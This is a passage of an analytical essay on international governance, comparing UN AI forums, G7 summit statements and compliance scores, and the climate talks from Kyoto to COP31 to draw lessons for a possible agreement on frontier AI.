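The resolution restricts both UN bodies to the non-military domain, although Guterres used the opening of the Dialogue to repeat his call for controls on autonomous weapons. Governments have discussed the military uses of AI at a separate series of summits, in The Hague in 2023, Seoul in 2024 and A Coruña, Spain, in 2026. The hosts invited participants to endorse a final text, and a government that declined could not stop the others. The share of attending governments that endorsed the text has fallen over the three summits.

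That trend could have several explanations, not all of them bad. If a host invites twice as many governments and keeps every earlier supporter, but none of the newcomers sign, the share falls by half. A text that demands more each time should also lose signatures, and Downs and colleagues would count that as progress if the remaining supporters carried it out. The worrying possibility is that governments no longer accept even the general principles they once did. Telling these explanations apart would require following the same governments from summit to summit and comparing what each text required of them. Which armed forces are missing also matters more than how many.

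National policy can limit the effect of these texts. In June 2026 President Trump replaced a Biden-era memorandum on AI in national security. According to Tanner and colleagues, his version gave the Defense Department 90 days to update its directive on autonomous weapons and ordered the government to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how it uses their products. Non-binding summit texts could not have prevented either change, regardless of who had endorsed them.

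One advantage of partial sign-up over the Geneva summary is that it records which governments endorsed the text. Others can then remind those governments of what they promised, whereas no delegation has to answer for a convergence that two co-chairs observed. The A Coruña meeting took place only this year, so it is too early to say whether the governments that endorsed its text have changed how they buy or use AI weapons.

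### What the next meetings inherit

The panel is in the strongest position of the three. Its members have three-year terms, and it has begun to publish shorter briefs on particular subjects. Its next annual report, which it can finish without American approval, will go to the New York session.

The Dialogue has a date, a task and new co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and of South Korea, but its future after May is uncertain. Under the resolution, the General Assembly will decide on any further session when it reviews the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement that led to both the Dialogue and the panel. The Center on International Cooperation expects that review in September 2027. Because the Assembly can vote, an American objection would not necessarily prevent another session, as the panel's appointment showed.

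Money may be a bigger difficulty. Under the resolution, the Secretary-General is to support both bodies "within existing resources", and any other funding is voluntary. Britain's institute and the science report that began at Bletchley lasted largely because a government paid for staff. The UN is short of funds, and participants in the Brookings discussion also thought the coming change in its leadership made the path forward unclear.

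The negotiation will be harder than anything in Geneva. The resolution does not specify how governments are to show that they agree on the common understandings. If the new co-chairs require consensus, any delegation can block it. The co-chairs must write a summary of the session anyway, so they could easily settle for that instead of agreement. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) attributes the difficulty to universality, which gives the process its legitimacy but also pulls it towards the lowest common denominator.

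Child protection is the most likely subject for a real agreement. It stood out in the co-chairs' summary, and a few weeks before the Geneva meeting G7 leaders had called for age-appropriate AI systems. Agreement on frontier risk is much less likely. The experts at the Brookings discussion doubted that the General Assembly would produce anything substantive that autumn unless the United States and China cooperated on specific problems, such as how to respond to incidents involving models that anyone can download.

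Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) proposes a way round this: coalitions of governments, researchers, civil society groups and AI laboratories would develop common standards on practical problems such as watermarking and detecting deepfakes. They could start without waiting for the UN. But they would have the usual weakness of small groups, and these examples are not closely related to the loss of control that worries the scientific panel.

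The Geneva meeting doesn't show whether a chair's summary serves as a first draft of an agreement or takes the place of one, because governments weren't supposed to negotiate there. The evidence will come in May, when the co-chairs will either get governments to accept common understandings or publish a second summary. The Assembly will then have about four months to decide whether a third Dialogue is worth holding.

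## The G7 since 2018: communiqués replaced by short statements

The leaders of the G7's seven rich democracies and the EU have usually negotiated a common text, so a host who drops the communiqué gives up more than the co-chairs in Geneva did by issuing a summary. Since the 2018 summit, every host who has received President Trump in person has gone without a communiqué.

The practice predates 2018. Koch's *Have the G7 or G8 Leaders Ever Agreed Not to Issue a Communiqué?* (2017) recorded that the host issued a summary of the leaders' discussion at five summits in a row, from 2002 to 2006. Those summits were still productive by the count in Kirton's *The G7 Evian Summit's Strong Performance* (2026). Leaders made an average of 233 commitments per summit, spread over 14 to 18 documents a year.

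### Charlevoix and Biarritz

In June 2018 at Charlevoix, the sherpas produced what *A Summit of Significant Success at G7 Charlevoix 2018* (Kirton, 2018) called a "hard-won consensus communiqué". But only part of the group approved some paragraphs, and the United States did not join the language on climate change, according to Digital Watch's *G7 focuses on implications of unilateral trade measures*.

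After Trump left early, Prime Minister Justin Trudeau criticized American tariffs at his closing press conference. Trump then withdrew his endorsement of the communiqué on Twitter, complaining of "false statements". Trudeau's office replied that he had said nothing new. The Lowy Institute's *G7 most honest summit ever* found that the underlying flaw was in the communiqué itself, because governments had been unwilling to describe how the trade talks had really gone.

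Peter Boehm, Canada's sherpa, told Van Dusen that the American negotiators had evidently lacked high-level approval for some of the wording. Agreement among sherpas therefore did not guarantee that the president would accept the text. France, the next host, decided not to negotiate a communiqué for Biarritz in 2019. By Boehm's account, it instead issued a chair's declaration and nine agreed statements. In CP24's *Canada not expecting traditional joint communique after G7 leaders meet in France* (2026), a Canadian official recalled that "virtually no pieces of paper" came out of Biarritz. That is an exaggeration, but the leaders made only 71 commitments there, less than a quarter of the 315 at Charlevoix.

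### Why Canada split the text in 2025

An example with invented numbers illustrates Canada's reasoning at Kananaskis. Suppose a communiqué covers seven subjects, each with a 90% chance of agreement, and a dispute over any one of them blocks the whole text. The communiqué then has only a 48% chance of being adopted. If the host offers seven separate texts instead, leaders will on average agree on more than six. The real advantage is smaller, because negotiators can also save a communiqué by deleting the disputed passage. At Charlevoix, however, the host had lost the American signature on everything else because of a quarrel over tariffs.

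Separate texts also have drawbacks. In one long negotiation, a government can accept a passage it dislikes in return for one it wants. When each subject has its own text, governments have less to trade, and the host tends to choose subjects on which they already agree.

The texts agreed at Kananaskis left out tariffs. Boehm thought a full discussion of them "could well have been the disaster moment". In its chair's summary, Canada referred instead to "an open and predictable trading regime". The format also allowed for unexpected agreement. All the leaders, including Trump, agreed to a statement on the fighting between Israel and Iran before he left a day early.

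The G7 leaders issued no joint statement on Ukraine in 2025, and accounts of why conflict. A senior Canadian official told reporters that the United States had wanted weaker language, and that Canada did not want to publish a weak statement and would put the other members' wording in its own summary (Burnaby Now, *G7 leaders sign joint statements on six subjects as summit wraps*, 2025). Carney's media director later said that nobody had ever planned a statement on Ukraine (StratNews Global, *Zelenskyy Departs G7 Summit With Canada Aid, Says Diplomacy In Crisis*). Italy's prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, agreed with the director and said that Carney had gone through the main points of his summary at a dinner with Trump present, "and we all agreed" (Nardi, *G7 statement supporting Ukraine kiboshed after U.S. demand to 'water down' language*, 2025).

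Meloni's version would explain why Boehm called the summary "agreed". It also fits the published wording, which six frustrated governments would have been unlikely to write alone. The summary began its passage on Ukraine with support for Trump's peace efforts and described the leaders as "resolute in exploring all options to maximize pressure on Russia". Canada seems to have used the summary to record a position that Trump could tolerate but might not have signed.

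### Evian: nine texts and a late agreement on Ukraine

France hosted again in June 2026, at Evian, and refined the Canadian method. Its officials expected disagreement, and the week before the summit President Macron's office said that France would cover Ukraine and the Middle East in its own statement (Leali, 2026, *G7 promises to support Ukraine and sanction Russia in joint declaration*). But the leaders reached agreement during the second day and published a joint text shortly after midnight.

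The G7 leaders agreed to send Ukraine more air defence systems and long-range weapons, and to strengthen sanctions on Russia, including on oil and gas (G7, 2026). They called this "the right moment" because Trump had delivered a deal to reopen the Strait of Hormuz, the shipping route that the war with Iran had closed.

By the end of the summit, all the leaders had adopted nine statements, and France added no chair's summary. Separate texts let guest countries choose which ones to support. South Korea endorsed seven of the nine, India and Brazil endorsed three each, and all five guests endorsed the one on children's online safety. No guest endorsed the text on Ukraine and other conflicts.

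### Are the leaders promising less?

The day after the summit, Kirton counted 182 commitments at Evian, against an average of 151 at earlier summits. His full assessment in July revised the figures to 172 and 154. Evian is above average in both counts, but the recent record looks different from that average, which includes the 1970s and 1980s, when a summit typically produced a few dozen commitments.

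| Summit | Closing text | Words | Commitments | Average compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taormina 2017 | Communiqué recording US dissent on climate | 8,614 | 180 | 79% |
| Charlevoix 2018 | Communiqué, later disowned by Trump | 11,224 | 315 | 76% |
| Biarritz 2019 | Chair's declaration and nine statements | 7,202 | 71 | 76% |
| Apulia 2024 | One long communiqué | 19,795 | 469 | 94% |
| Kananaskis 2025 | Chair's summary and issue statements | 6,140 | 150 | 80% |
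| Evian 2026 | Nine issue statements | 9,161 | 172 | Not yet scored |

The four summits from 2021 to 2024, when Joe Biden was president, averaged 535 commitments, so Evian produced about a third as many. The format alone can't explain the fall, because the 2017 and 2018 summits averaged only about 250 even with a communiqué. The three later summits without one averaged about 130, which suggests the format may have made some difference, but five summits are far too few to be sure. The selection problem also applies here, since hosts dropped the communiqué because they expected trouble.

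Ambition is harder to measure. Kirton rated 54% of Evian's commitments as strongly worded, but only 5 of the 19 in the statement on Ukraine and other conflicts, the lowest share in any of the nine texts. Only eight of the 172 commitments had a precise deadline. The leaders affirmed democracy and human rights four times, compared with 20 times at Kananaskis.

The subjects they left out matter more. At Charlevoix, the other members kept their language on climate change in the communiqué without American support. Evian produced no commitments on climate change and no statement on gender equality. Issue statements protected the agreement on everything France chose to include, but left out subjects on which the other six still agreed.

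### How the G7 Research Group scores compliance

Most claims about whether the G7 keeps its commitments rest on work by the G7 Research Group, a network of scholars and students based at the University of Toronto. Each year the group selects some of the leaders' commitments and searches public sources for what each member did about them before the next summit. A member scores +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for doing nothing or acting against the commitment. The group averages the scores and converts them to a percentage, where +1 is 100%, 0 is 50% and −1 is 0%.

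The sentence about pressure on Russia shows how this works. Canada, France, Germany, Italy, the UK and the EU each scored +1, Japan scored 0 and the United States scored −1. The average is 5/8, or about 0.63, which converts to 81%. The score is this high partly because the United States has the same weight as any other member, though its sanctions could add more pressure than most. The sentence also comes from Canada's own summary, so the group was scoring the United States on a promise that Washington may never have formally made.

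The *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026) assessed 20 of the summit's roughly 150 commitments and found average compliance of 80%. The EU scored highest at 95%, followed by Canada, the host, at 93%. France and the United States each scored 73%, and Japan scored 65%.

Kirton calculates an average of 78% over all summits. Yearly scores rose to 94% in 2023 and 2024 before falling back in 2025. Small differences between years mean little, since van Nieuwstadt and Goheen give 96% and 92% for 2023 and 2024. *G7 France* (2026), the G7 Research Group's volume for the Evian summit, gives averages of 70% for trade and 74% for digital subjects, including AI. The digital scores include a low of 72% for 2019 and 97% for 2023.

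Members did better than that on the AI promises they made in 2025. They scored 88% both on continuing to invest in programmes that help small firms adopt AI and on using AI to build secure and affordable energy systems. Their average across six digital commitments, which also cover closing digital divides and quantum technology, rose from 83% in December to 91%.

These scores are good, but the promises required little. Several G7 governments would probably have subsidized AI for small firms without a summit. The lowest score, 31%, was for a promise to develop a joint roadmap for trade in critical minerals, with minimum standards for producers. No member fully complied. Governments could meet the AI promises separately through their existing programmes, whereas the roadmap required them to agree on something new.

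Some evidence suggests that governments do not keep only their easy promises. Kokotsis's *G7 France* reports that members complied with 86% of strongly worded energy commitments and 81% of weaker ones, the reverse of what we would expect if they kept only the easy ones. But a strongly worded commitment is not necessarily demanding, and a firm promise may even be a sign that the government was about to act anyway.

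The researchers also don't estimate what governments would have done without the summit. All eight members scored 100% on border management, for example, but voters were already pushing most of them to act. The scores are more useful for identifying broken promises, such as the American one on Russia.

### From Hiroshima to children's safety

The problem with counting is worst for AI. G7 leaders launched the Hiroshima AI process in May 2023 to promote safe and trustworthy AI, according to Politico's *G7 skirts touchy AI safety discussion* (2025). The process produced a voluntary code of conduct, under which companies building the most advanced systems should identify and reduce risks before and after release. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, runs a framework for companies to report how they follow the code. This framework gave the process a working institution, which the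 Bletchley Declaration never had.

At Kananaskis two years later, the G7 (2025) leaders' statement on "AI for Prosperity" was mostly about getting governments and small businesses to use AI. The word "risks" appears once, about developing countries missing out on the technology, and "safe" appears only in the name of an earlier plan on AI at work. The leaders had earlier presented the Hiroshima process as a way to restrain developers. In the 2025 statement they mentioned it several times, but chiefly as a way to build trust among customers, and promised to publicize the OECD's reporting framework.

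Shamir and Khullar (2025), in *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance*, criticized the near absence of any discussion at Kananaskis of governing the leading models. Scott, in *G7 France*, counted a record 70 commitments on AI and other digital subjects at the 2025 summit, up from 37 in 2023, even though the content on severe risks had almost disappeared.

The Evian summit followed a shock that might have changed this. On 12 June, three days before the summit, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend two of its frontier models on national security grounds, and the company shut them down worldwide. *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) describes how this exposed the other members' dependence on American systems. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined the leaders for a session on the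 last day. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a US-led alliance to set rules for AI, but nothing binding came of it, according to *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026).

The texts contain very little on frontier models. In the G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026), the leaders asked finance ministers and central bankers to "further discuss" the opportunities and risks of AI, and a group of cyber experts to share more information "as appropriate". Kirton found no commitments on AI in general, and no reaffirmation of those made at Kananaskis. He suggests the other members were waiting for Washington to decide what common regulation it would accept.

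In their Evian call on protecting minors, the G7 leaders wrote only that research "benefits from" shared data, impartial evaluations and common standards for assessing AI models. The passage covers only research into effects on children. Bitter cited it as an agreement on all three and thought Evian made up in substance for what it lacked in numbers, which is too generous. The call is still useful on its narrow subject. The leaders also asked for safer default settings on chatbots, and ministers have until the end of this year to assess progress.

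Macron described a larger result that was not in any of the nine statements. At his closing press conference, he said the leaders had agreed to build a platform where democracies would set common standards for frontier models, and ministers would meet in September to finish the work (Macron 2026, in *G7*). That month, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said he had talked to his counterparts about an organization to tackle AI safety (The Canadian Press, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*, 2026).

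On 20 October the G7's digital ministers met online to discuss AI security and the protection of young people. The meeting produced a chair's statement on AI security, with a high-level expert group as one option (春夏冬, 2026, *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢*). The talks have therefore continued for four months, which has some value. But on AI security, the AI subject that matters most for catastrophic risk, the G7 has only a text in the host's name, as it did on Ukraine at Kananaskis.

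### Did the missing statement of 2025 make the one of 2026 possible?

Kirton gave Evian an A−, his grade for a strong performance. Chatham House judged in *Macron's Evian summit shows the limits Trump places on the G7* (2026) that France had achieved as much as anyone could have expected, but well short of what the world needed. They agree on most of the facts, and both praised the text on Ukraine and regretted the silence on climate change. Their verdicts differ mainly because Kirton compares Evian with other summits, while Chatham House compares it with the problems that the leaders did not address.

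Chatham House also shows how much France did to keep Trump involved. Macron moved the summit to avoid clashing with Trump's birthday celebrations. He invited Kenya instead of South Africa after Trump threatened a boycott. He also kept climate change, the trading system and broad rules for digital technology off the agenda. Counts of commitments don't include these concessions.

A supporter of the short statements could point to Ukraine. Canada avoided a public rupture in 2025, the leaders kept talking, and a year later Trump signed a stronger text than the one he had reportedly resisted. The wording is at least consistent with this, since the leaders were "exploring" ways to press Russia in 2025 and committed to strengthening sanctions in 2026. *The Road to France's 2026 G7 Evian Summit* (G7 Research Group, 2026) lists a joint leaders' statement on the war from February 2026, so some agreement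 had returned before Evian.

But Trump had other reasons to change his position. Carney said at Evian that Trump had come round to a more realistic view of the war (Landauro 2026, *US, Trump have changed to more realistic view of war in Ukraine*). Kirton attributes the change to Ukraine's success on the battlefield and Trump's need for popularity before the midterm elections. The Iran deal was also expected to ease the oil shortage, which made sanctions on Russian oil less costly, and the leaders gave the deal as their reason for acting now. Any of these could have produced the agreement regardless of what Canada had published the year before.

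Charlevoix also counts against the optimistic account. That summit ended in the kind of public quarrel that Canada later worked to avoid, yet Trump still went to Biarritz the next year and agreed to nine statements. A quarrel at Kananaskis might have done no lasting harm either. The evidence supports the weaker claim that dropping the communiqué did not stop the leaders from agreeing once their interests had moved closer together. The loose format may have helped on the night, because France could replace its planned statement with a joint one as soon as Trump was willing.

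Chatham House thinks France should perhaps have tried another option. The other six members and their guests could have published extra declarations on the missing subjects, without using the G7's name or asking the United States to sign. A stronger text on frontier AI would have been an obvious candidate, though it would have had limited reach without the United States. France decided not to risk offending Trump, so nobody knows whether he would have walked out or ignored the declarations.

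## Climate: from the Copenhagen Accord to the Paris Agreement

France kept climate change off the agenda at Evian to avoid a quarrel with Washington. The UN climate talks can't do that because climate change is their only subject. Governments there have been trying to accommodate the United States for almost thirty years.

The talks take place under the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, a 1992 treaty that aims to prevent "dangerous" human interference with the climate, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *UN Climate Talks*. Its members meet every year at a Conference of the Parties, or COP. The convention doesn't set numerical limits on individual countries' emissions, so governments had to negotiate those later.

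### Kyoto: binding targets and two departures

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 gave industrialized countries binding limits for the years 2008 to 2012, averaging about 5% below their 1990 emissions. Developing countries, including China, had no limits. Earlier in 1997, the US Senate had voted 95 to 0 against joining any agreement of that kind. The Clinton administration signed the protocol but never sent it to the Senate, and President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001.

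Kyoto also required a country that exceeded its limit to make up the excess in the next period, plus another 30%, and barred it from selling emission credits. Canada had promised a 6% cut, but its emissions rose well above the 1990 level. In December 2011 it announced that it would leave, and its environment minister put the cost of buying enough credits to comply at about 14 billion Canadian dollars. The withdrawal took effect a year later, about two weeks before the period ended, and Canada never faced these penalties.

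*Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol in the first commitment period* (Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen, 2016) examines the final data for the 36 countries that stayed in the protocol and participated fully, and finds that all of them complied. Only nine, including Japan, Spain and Norway, emitted more than they had promised. Together, these nine exceeded their limits by about 1% of the yearly emissions that the protocol capped. They covered the excess through Kyoto's "flexibility mechanisms", which let a country buy credits from others that had emitted less than their limit or pay for cuts in developing countries.

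The 100% compliance rate leaves out the two countries for which the targets were hardest to accept. Some of the remaining countries also had easy targets, as Russia did after the Soviet collapse. Shishlov and colleagues calculated that the group as a whole would have complied even without the windfall from the former Eastern bloc. But these figures don't show how much the protocol itself reduced emissions.

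Kyoto's second period shows how narrow a binding agreement can become. Japan, Russia and New Zealand declined new targets, and the countries that accepted them produced less than 15% of global emissions. Ratification was so slow that the amendment setting the targets took effect on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period it covered.

### Copenhagen: a text that the conference only noted

Governments had planned to agree on a broader successor to Kyoto at Copenhagen in December 2009. After nearly two weeks, the formal negotiations had produced long drafts full of brackets marking passages still in dispute. On the last scheduled day, about two dozen leaders tried to write a short political text. President Obama settled the main remaining points that evening with the leaders of China, India, Brazil and South Africa, and announced the deal before most delegations had seen it.

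The Copenhagen Accord was only a few pages long. It recognized the scientific view that warming should stay below 2°C. Rich countries promised $30 billion in climate finance over three years and set a goal of raising $100 billion a year by 2020. The accord ended with two empty tables, one for industrialized countries' targets and the other for developing countries' actions. Governments had until 31 January 2010 to send in whatever they were willing to promise.

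The full conference took up the text in the middle of the night. A handful of countries, including Tuvalu, Venezuela, Bolivia, Cuba, Nicaragua and Sudan, objected, some because they thought it too weak and some because a small group had written it without them. After hours of argument, the conference only "took note" of the accord. Governments could ask the UN to list them as supporters, and more than 140 eventually did.

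At the time this looked like a failure, and it did fail to produce a binding successor to Kyoto. But the accord got numerical targets from countries that had never accepted any. The United States offered to cut its emissions by about 17% from 2005 levels by 2020, and China promised to lower the carbon dioxide it emitted per unit of economic output by 40 to 45%. China announced that it had reached its target about three years early. The United States met its target with help from the pandemic, which shut down much of the economy in 2020. By Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's reasoning, neither result proves that the pledge changed anything.

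### Cancún: one objection overruled

Mexico hosted the next conference, in Cancún in December 2010, and brought most of the accord's content into the formal process. Otherwise, the accord could have remained a side document.

The UN secretariat collected the national pledges in official documents, and the Cancún decision "took note" of them, so the conference still did not endorse the size of anyone's pledge. It did formally adopt the 2°C goal, set up the Green Climate Fund, and require countries to report on their progress, with international review of the reports. A text that five leaders had put together in an evening became the basis of a system covering nearly every country, including those whose objections had blocked the text's adoption at the previous conference.

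Bolivia still objected, arguing that the pledges would allow disastrous warming. Patricia Espinosa, the Mexican foreign minister, who was chairing, replied that consensus did not mean unanimity and that one delegation could not veto what more than 190 others supported. She said the record would include Bolivia's position and declared the decisions adopted. Bolivia protested that she had broken the rules, but the decisions stood.

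Two years later the Qatari chair of the Doha conference similarly overruled Russia, Belarus and Ukraine. In June 2013 the three countries insisted that a negotiating body in Bonn first discuss how the talks make decisions, and that body did no substantive work for its whole two-week session. Chairs can sometimes ignore an isolated objector, but a state like Russia can respond by blocking later talks. Overruling the United States on frontier AI would achieve little even without retaliation, since its companies would remain outside the agreement.

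### Paris: what governments softened and what they kept firm

The 2015 Paris Agreement extended the method of the Copenhagen tables. Each government writes its own pledge, called a nationally determined contribution, and most had submitted one before the conference ended. The United States and China had announced their targets together in November 2014, which removed the old American complaint that China was promising nothing.

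The obstacle for the United States was the Senate, where a new treaty needs a two-thirds majority. Because the Senate had already approved the 1992 convention, Obama's lawyers believed he could join the new agreement on his own authority if it imposed no new legal limits on American emissions and no new financial obligations. Other governments accepted those conditions and designed the agreement to meet them.

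| Part of the agreement | What it asks | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the national target | Whatever each government chooses | None |
| Leadership by rich countries | They "should" adopt cuts covering their whole economy | None |
| A new pledge | Each country "shall" submit one every five years | Binding |
| Domestic policies | Each country "shall" pursue measures aimed at meeting its pledge | Binding, but achieving the target is not |
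| Reporting | Each country "shall" report its emissions and its progress, and experts review the reports | Binding |
| Collective review | The members assess their overall progress every five years, starting in 2023 | Binding |
| Missing a target | A committee offers help and may not punish | No penalty |

The second dispute nearly stopped the deal. The final draft, which the French presidency distributed on the last day, had "shall" where earlier versions had "should". American lawyers noticed, and Secretary of State John Kerry told the French that the United States could not join with that wording. When the closing session began, a UN official read out a list of technical corrections that included the change back to "should". Laurent Fabius, the French foreign minister, then declared the agreement adopted. Nicaragua, which opposed the text as too weak, had to state its objection afterwards,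 but it joined the agreement two years later.

In Abbott and Snidal's terms, the Paris Agreement has low obligation on targets, fairly high precision on procedure, and some delegation to expert reviewers. This is much better than a declaration that is soft on all three. The agreement also took effect in less than a year, while the Kyoto Protocol took more than seven.

Governments have followed the firm parts of the Paris Agreement less closely than the word "shall" suggests. They owed new pledges in February 2025. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) compares pledges with the emissions cuts needed each year, and its *Emissions Gap Report 2025, Key Messages* (2025) found that only 60 members of the agreement, covering 63% of global emissions, had submitted or announced targets for 2035 by the end of that September. A year later, around two thirds of all countries had done so. The duty to submit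 a pledge seems to get most governments to write one eventually, but many treat the deadline as approximate because there is no penalty for lateness.

### The United States leaves, returns and leaves again

President Trump announced in 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement. Members could not give notice in the first three years and then had to wait a year after giving it, so the exit took effect only in November 2020. President Biden brought the country back on 19 February 2021, according to Harvard's environmental and energy law programme (EELP). Trump began a second withdrawal when he returned to office, and it took effect on 27 January 2026. Schonhardt (2026) reported that day in *So long, Paris* that the United States is the only country to have left.

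By this count, the United States was formally a member for almost nine of the agreement's first ten years in force, but during more than four of those nine years its president had already said it would leave. The same arrangement let Obama join, Trump withdraw and Biden return without the Senate's approval. Returning to a ratified treaty might have been harder.

The latest withdrawal goes further than leaving the Paris Agreement. On 27 February 2026 the United States gave notice that it would leave the 1992 convention itself, effective a year later, according to the United Nations' *United States of America* (2026). Carbon Brief's *Q&A* notes that no other country has announced such a step. Only members of the convention can belong to the Paris Agreement, so a future president would have to rejoin both. Lawyers disagree about whether rejoining would need a new Senate vote. The Senate's 1992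 approval of the convention had been the legal basis for the compromise in Paris.

Simon Stiell, the head of the UN climate secretariat, responded in UN Climate Change's *Step back from climate cooperation will hurt U.S. economy* (2026) that "all other nations are stepping forward together". This was too generous, since many pledges were late, but no other country has followed the United States out of the Paris Agreement. The agreement has now survived two departures by the United States, the world's second-largest emitter. During the first Trump presidency, G20 governments kept supportive language on Paris by recording the American dissent beside it.

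The agreement has not protected American climate policy. US emissions rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025, far more than any other country's, because electricity demand grew and coal use revived, according to UNEP findings reported in ABC News' *UN projections say world is losing ground* (2026). Harlan's *U.S. Is an Outlier Among Rich Nations in Slowing Climate Progress* (2026) reports that recent policy changes will add another 0.9 billion tonnes by 2030, about as much as Japan emits in a year. The United States still expects its emissions to fall, but more slowly than before.

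### How much did Paris lower expected warming?

When governments adopted the Paris Agreement, projections put warming this century at 3 to 3.5°C. UNEP's latest report, from October 2026, projects 2.6°C if countries carry out all their pledges and 2.8°C if they continue their current policies. Based on the more cautious current-policies figure, projected warming has fallen by 0.2 to 0.7°C in eleven years.

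Projected warming under countries' pledges is now rising. ABC News put the increase since last year at 0.1°C and Harlan put it at 0.3°C. They probably used different starting points, because UNEP's 2025 estimate was 2.3°C with all pledges and 2.5°C without those that depended on outside aid. About half of the 0.3°C increase came from removing the American pledge. UNEP has also accepted that warming will pass 1.5°C, the lower of the two limits in the Paris Agreement.

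Some of the improvement since 2015 is certainly due to things other than Paris. Solar and wind power grew faster than the most optimistic forecasts, helped by subsidies in Germany and China that began long before 2015. Cheap natural gas had been replacing coal in the United States since the late 2000s. The projections also fell by 0.3°C between UNEP's 2024 and 2025 reports, but UNEP attributed a third of that drop to changes in its own methods.

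The growth of global emissions also slowed, from an average of 1.7% a year between 1990 and 2015 to 0.8% since 2016, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). The change coincided with both the agreement and a slowdown in Chinese heavy industry, and the period since 2016 includes the pandemic. Over the past decade, 63 countries reduced their emissions and 124 increased them, and the increases were four times as large as the reductions. Nearly all of these countries belonged to the agreement, so membership alone can't explain the difference between them.

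It is still reasonable to think that Paris had some effect. The executive summary of UNEP's latest report, reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), cites evidence that climate policies reduce emissions. Some governments wrote climate laws and plans to have something to submit, and a shared long-term goal probably gave investors more confidence in clean energy. Simmons described a similar effect for the IMF's payments rules, where a public commitment helped a new policy through its fragile early years. But von Stein's objection also applies here, because governments choose their own targets and can write down what they already plan to do.

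The pledges are also far too small. According to UNEP, the new ones would cut emissions by 11 to 15% between 2025 and 2035, while keeping warming below 2°C would take a cut of about 24%. The alternative was a treaty with deeper binding targets, but judging by Kyoto, it would have covered only a small share of emissions, because the United States would have stayed out and several other large emitters would have refused new limits.

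### Belém and Antalya: consensus fails without the United States

The outcome of COP30 suggests that American resistance is not the main obstacle to stronger texts. The United States sent no delegation to the conference, held in Belém in November 2025, Scientific American reported. Governments agreed to call for tripling finance for adaptation to climate change, but the agreed text left out the plan for moving away from fossil fuels, which remained Brazil's own initiative.

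This was potentially a new Copenhagen Accord, since a document without general approval could gather supporters and enter the formal process later. Its supporters tried this a year later at COP31 in Antalya, Turkey, but failed. The conference ended on 22 November 2026, two days late, without an overall political decision. That had not happened since 2009, according to European Parliament Research's *COP31 climate change conference* (2026).

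Turkey and Australia, which shared the COP 31 presidency, had proposed an "Antalya pact" that did not mention fossil fuels and gave carbon capture a prominent role. European Parliament Research reports that more than 130 COP members refused to adopt it without a reference to the transition away from fossil fuels, while Russia and oil exporters led by Saudi Arabia blocked any such reference. In *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, written for the Third World Network, an advocacy group, Chatterjee and Kung (2026) instead blame the EU for threatening to walk out. They dispute the figure of 130 because several large groups of developing countries did not support the demand. They also write that many developing countries would have adopted the pact despite its weaknesses.

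Each account comes from an organization on one side of the argument, and Chatterjee and Kung rely partly on unnamed sources. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that the EU, the UK and several climate-vulnerable countries rejected the pact in the final hours. By any of these accounts, a chair could not have done what Espinosa did in Cancún, because both sides had many objectors.

All members had accepted the disputed wording on the transition away from fossil fuels as part of a comprehensive text at COP28 in Dubai in 2023, but three years later some of them would not repeat it. This weakens the argument that a host who insists on full consensus gets a more durable commitment.

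Unlike Britain in New Delhi, the EU preferred no text to a weak one, which it thought would legitimize continued use of fossil fuels. That kept the presidency from presenting a retreat as a success, but it also left governments without agreement on guidance for future national pledges or on a programme for faster emission cuts. Both subjects move automatically to the next conference.

Much of the other work survived because the talks handle it as separate agenda items. Governments adopted decisions on finance, adaptation and support for workers in declining industries, although Carbon Brief and Chatterjee and Kung both consider the results modest. Outside the formal talks, around 80 countries signed a pledge to get 35% of their final energy consumption from electricity by 2035. Electrification was one of the presidency's main themes. The pledge did not require the electricity to be clean,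 which let more countries sign but also means a country could meet the target by burning more coal.

One negotiator suggested that the hosts publish a "Presidency declaration" and limit the formal decision to points everyone agreed on. Another asked the hosts to stop producing overall political decisions. Others want to change the consensus rule, but in Antalya the members discussed how decisions are made at the talks and could not reach consensus.

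### How far AI resembles climate change

An AI agreement would face a similar problem in American politics. A president who wants one may not find 67 senators to ratify it, and the next president can abandon an agreement that avoids the Senate. The Paris design offers a possible way to manage this. Each government could choose its own limits on dangerous AI capabilities but accept a binding duty to publish them, report incidents and test results, and let outside experts review the reports. In the Seoul commitments, companies likewise set their own thresholds, but they had no binding duty to report. The present US administration has called for the total rejection of global governance of AI, so it might refuse even these procedures.

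Far fewer countries matter to an AI agreement than to a climate agreement. The G20's member countries produce 76% of the world's emissions, and the United States alone produces roughly a tenth, so the Paris Agreement can lose its most difficult member and still cover most emissions. An AI agreement without the United States would leave out about three quarters of the computing power in the largest supercomputers. But a deal between only two governments could cover 90% of it, and Obama's bargain in Copenhagen shows how quickly a few leaders can settle terms when they want to. Smaller states would have good reason to complain about such a deal, as Tuvalu and Bolivia did about the Copenhagen Accord.

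A more serious difference is how fast AI changes. Governments took six years to get from the Copenhagen Accord to the Paris Agreement, and they revise their pledges every five years. At the pace estimated by the UN's scientific panel on AI, the length of software tasks that AI agents can handle would grow at least 380-fold in five years. A similar agreement on AI would need updates at least once a year, and probably a way to call an emergency review when a new model turns out to be dangerous.

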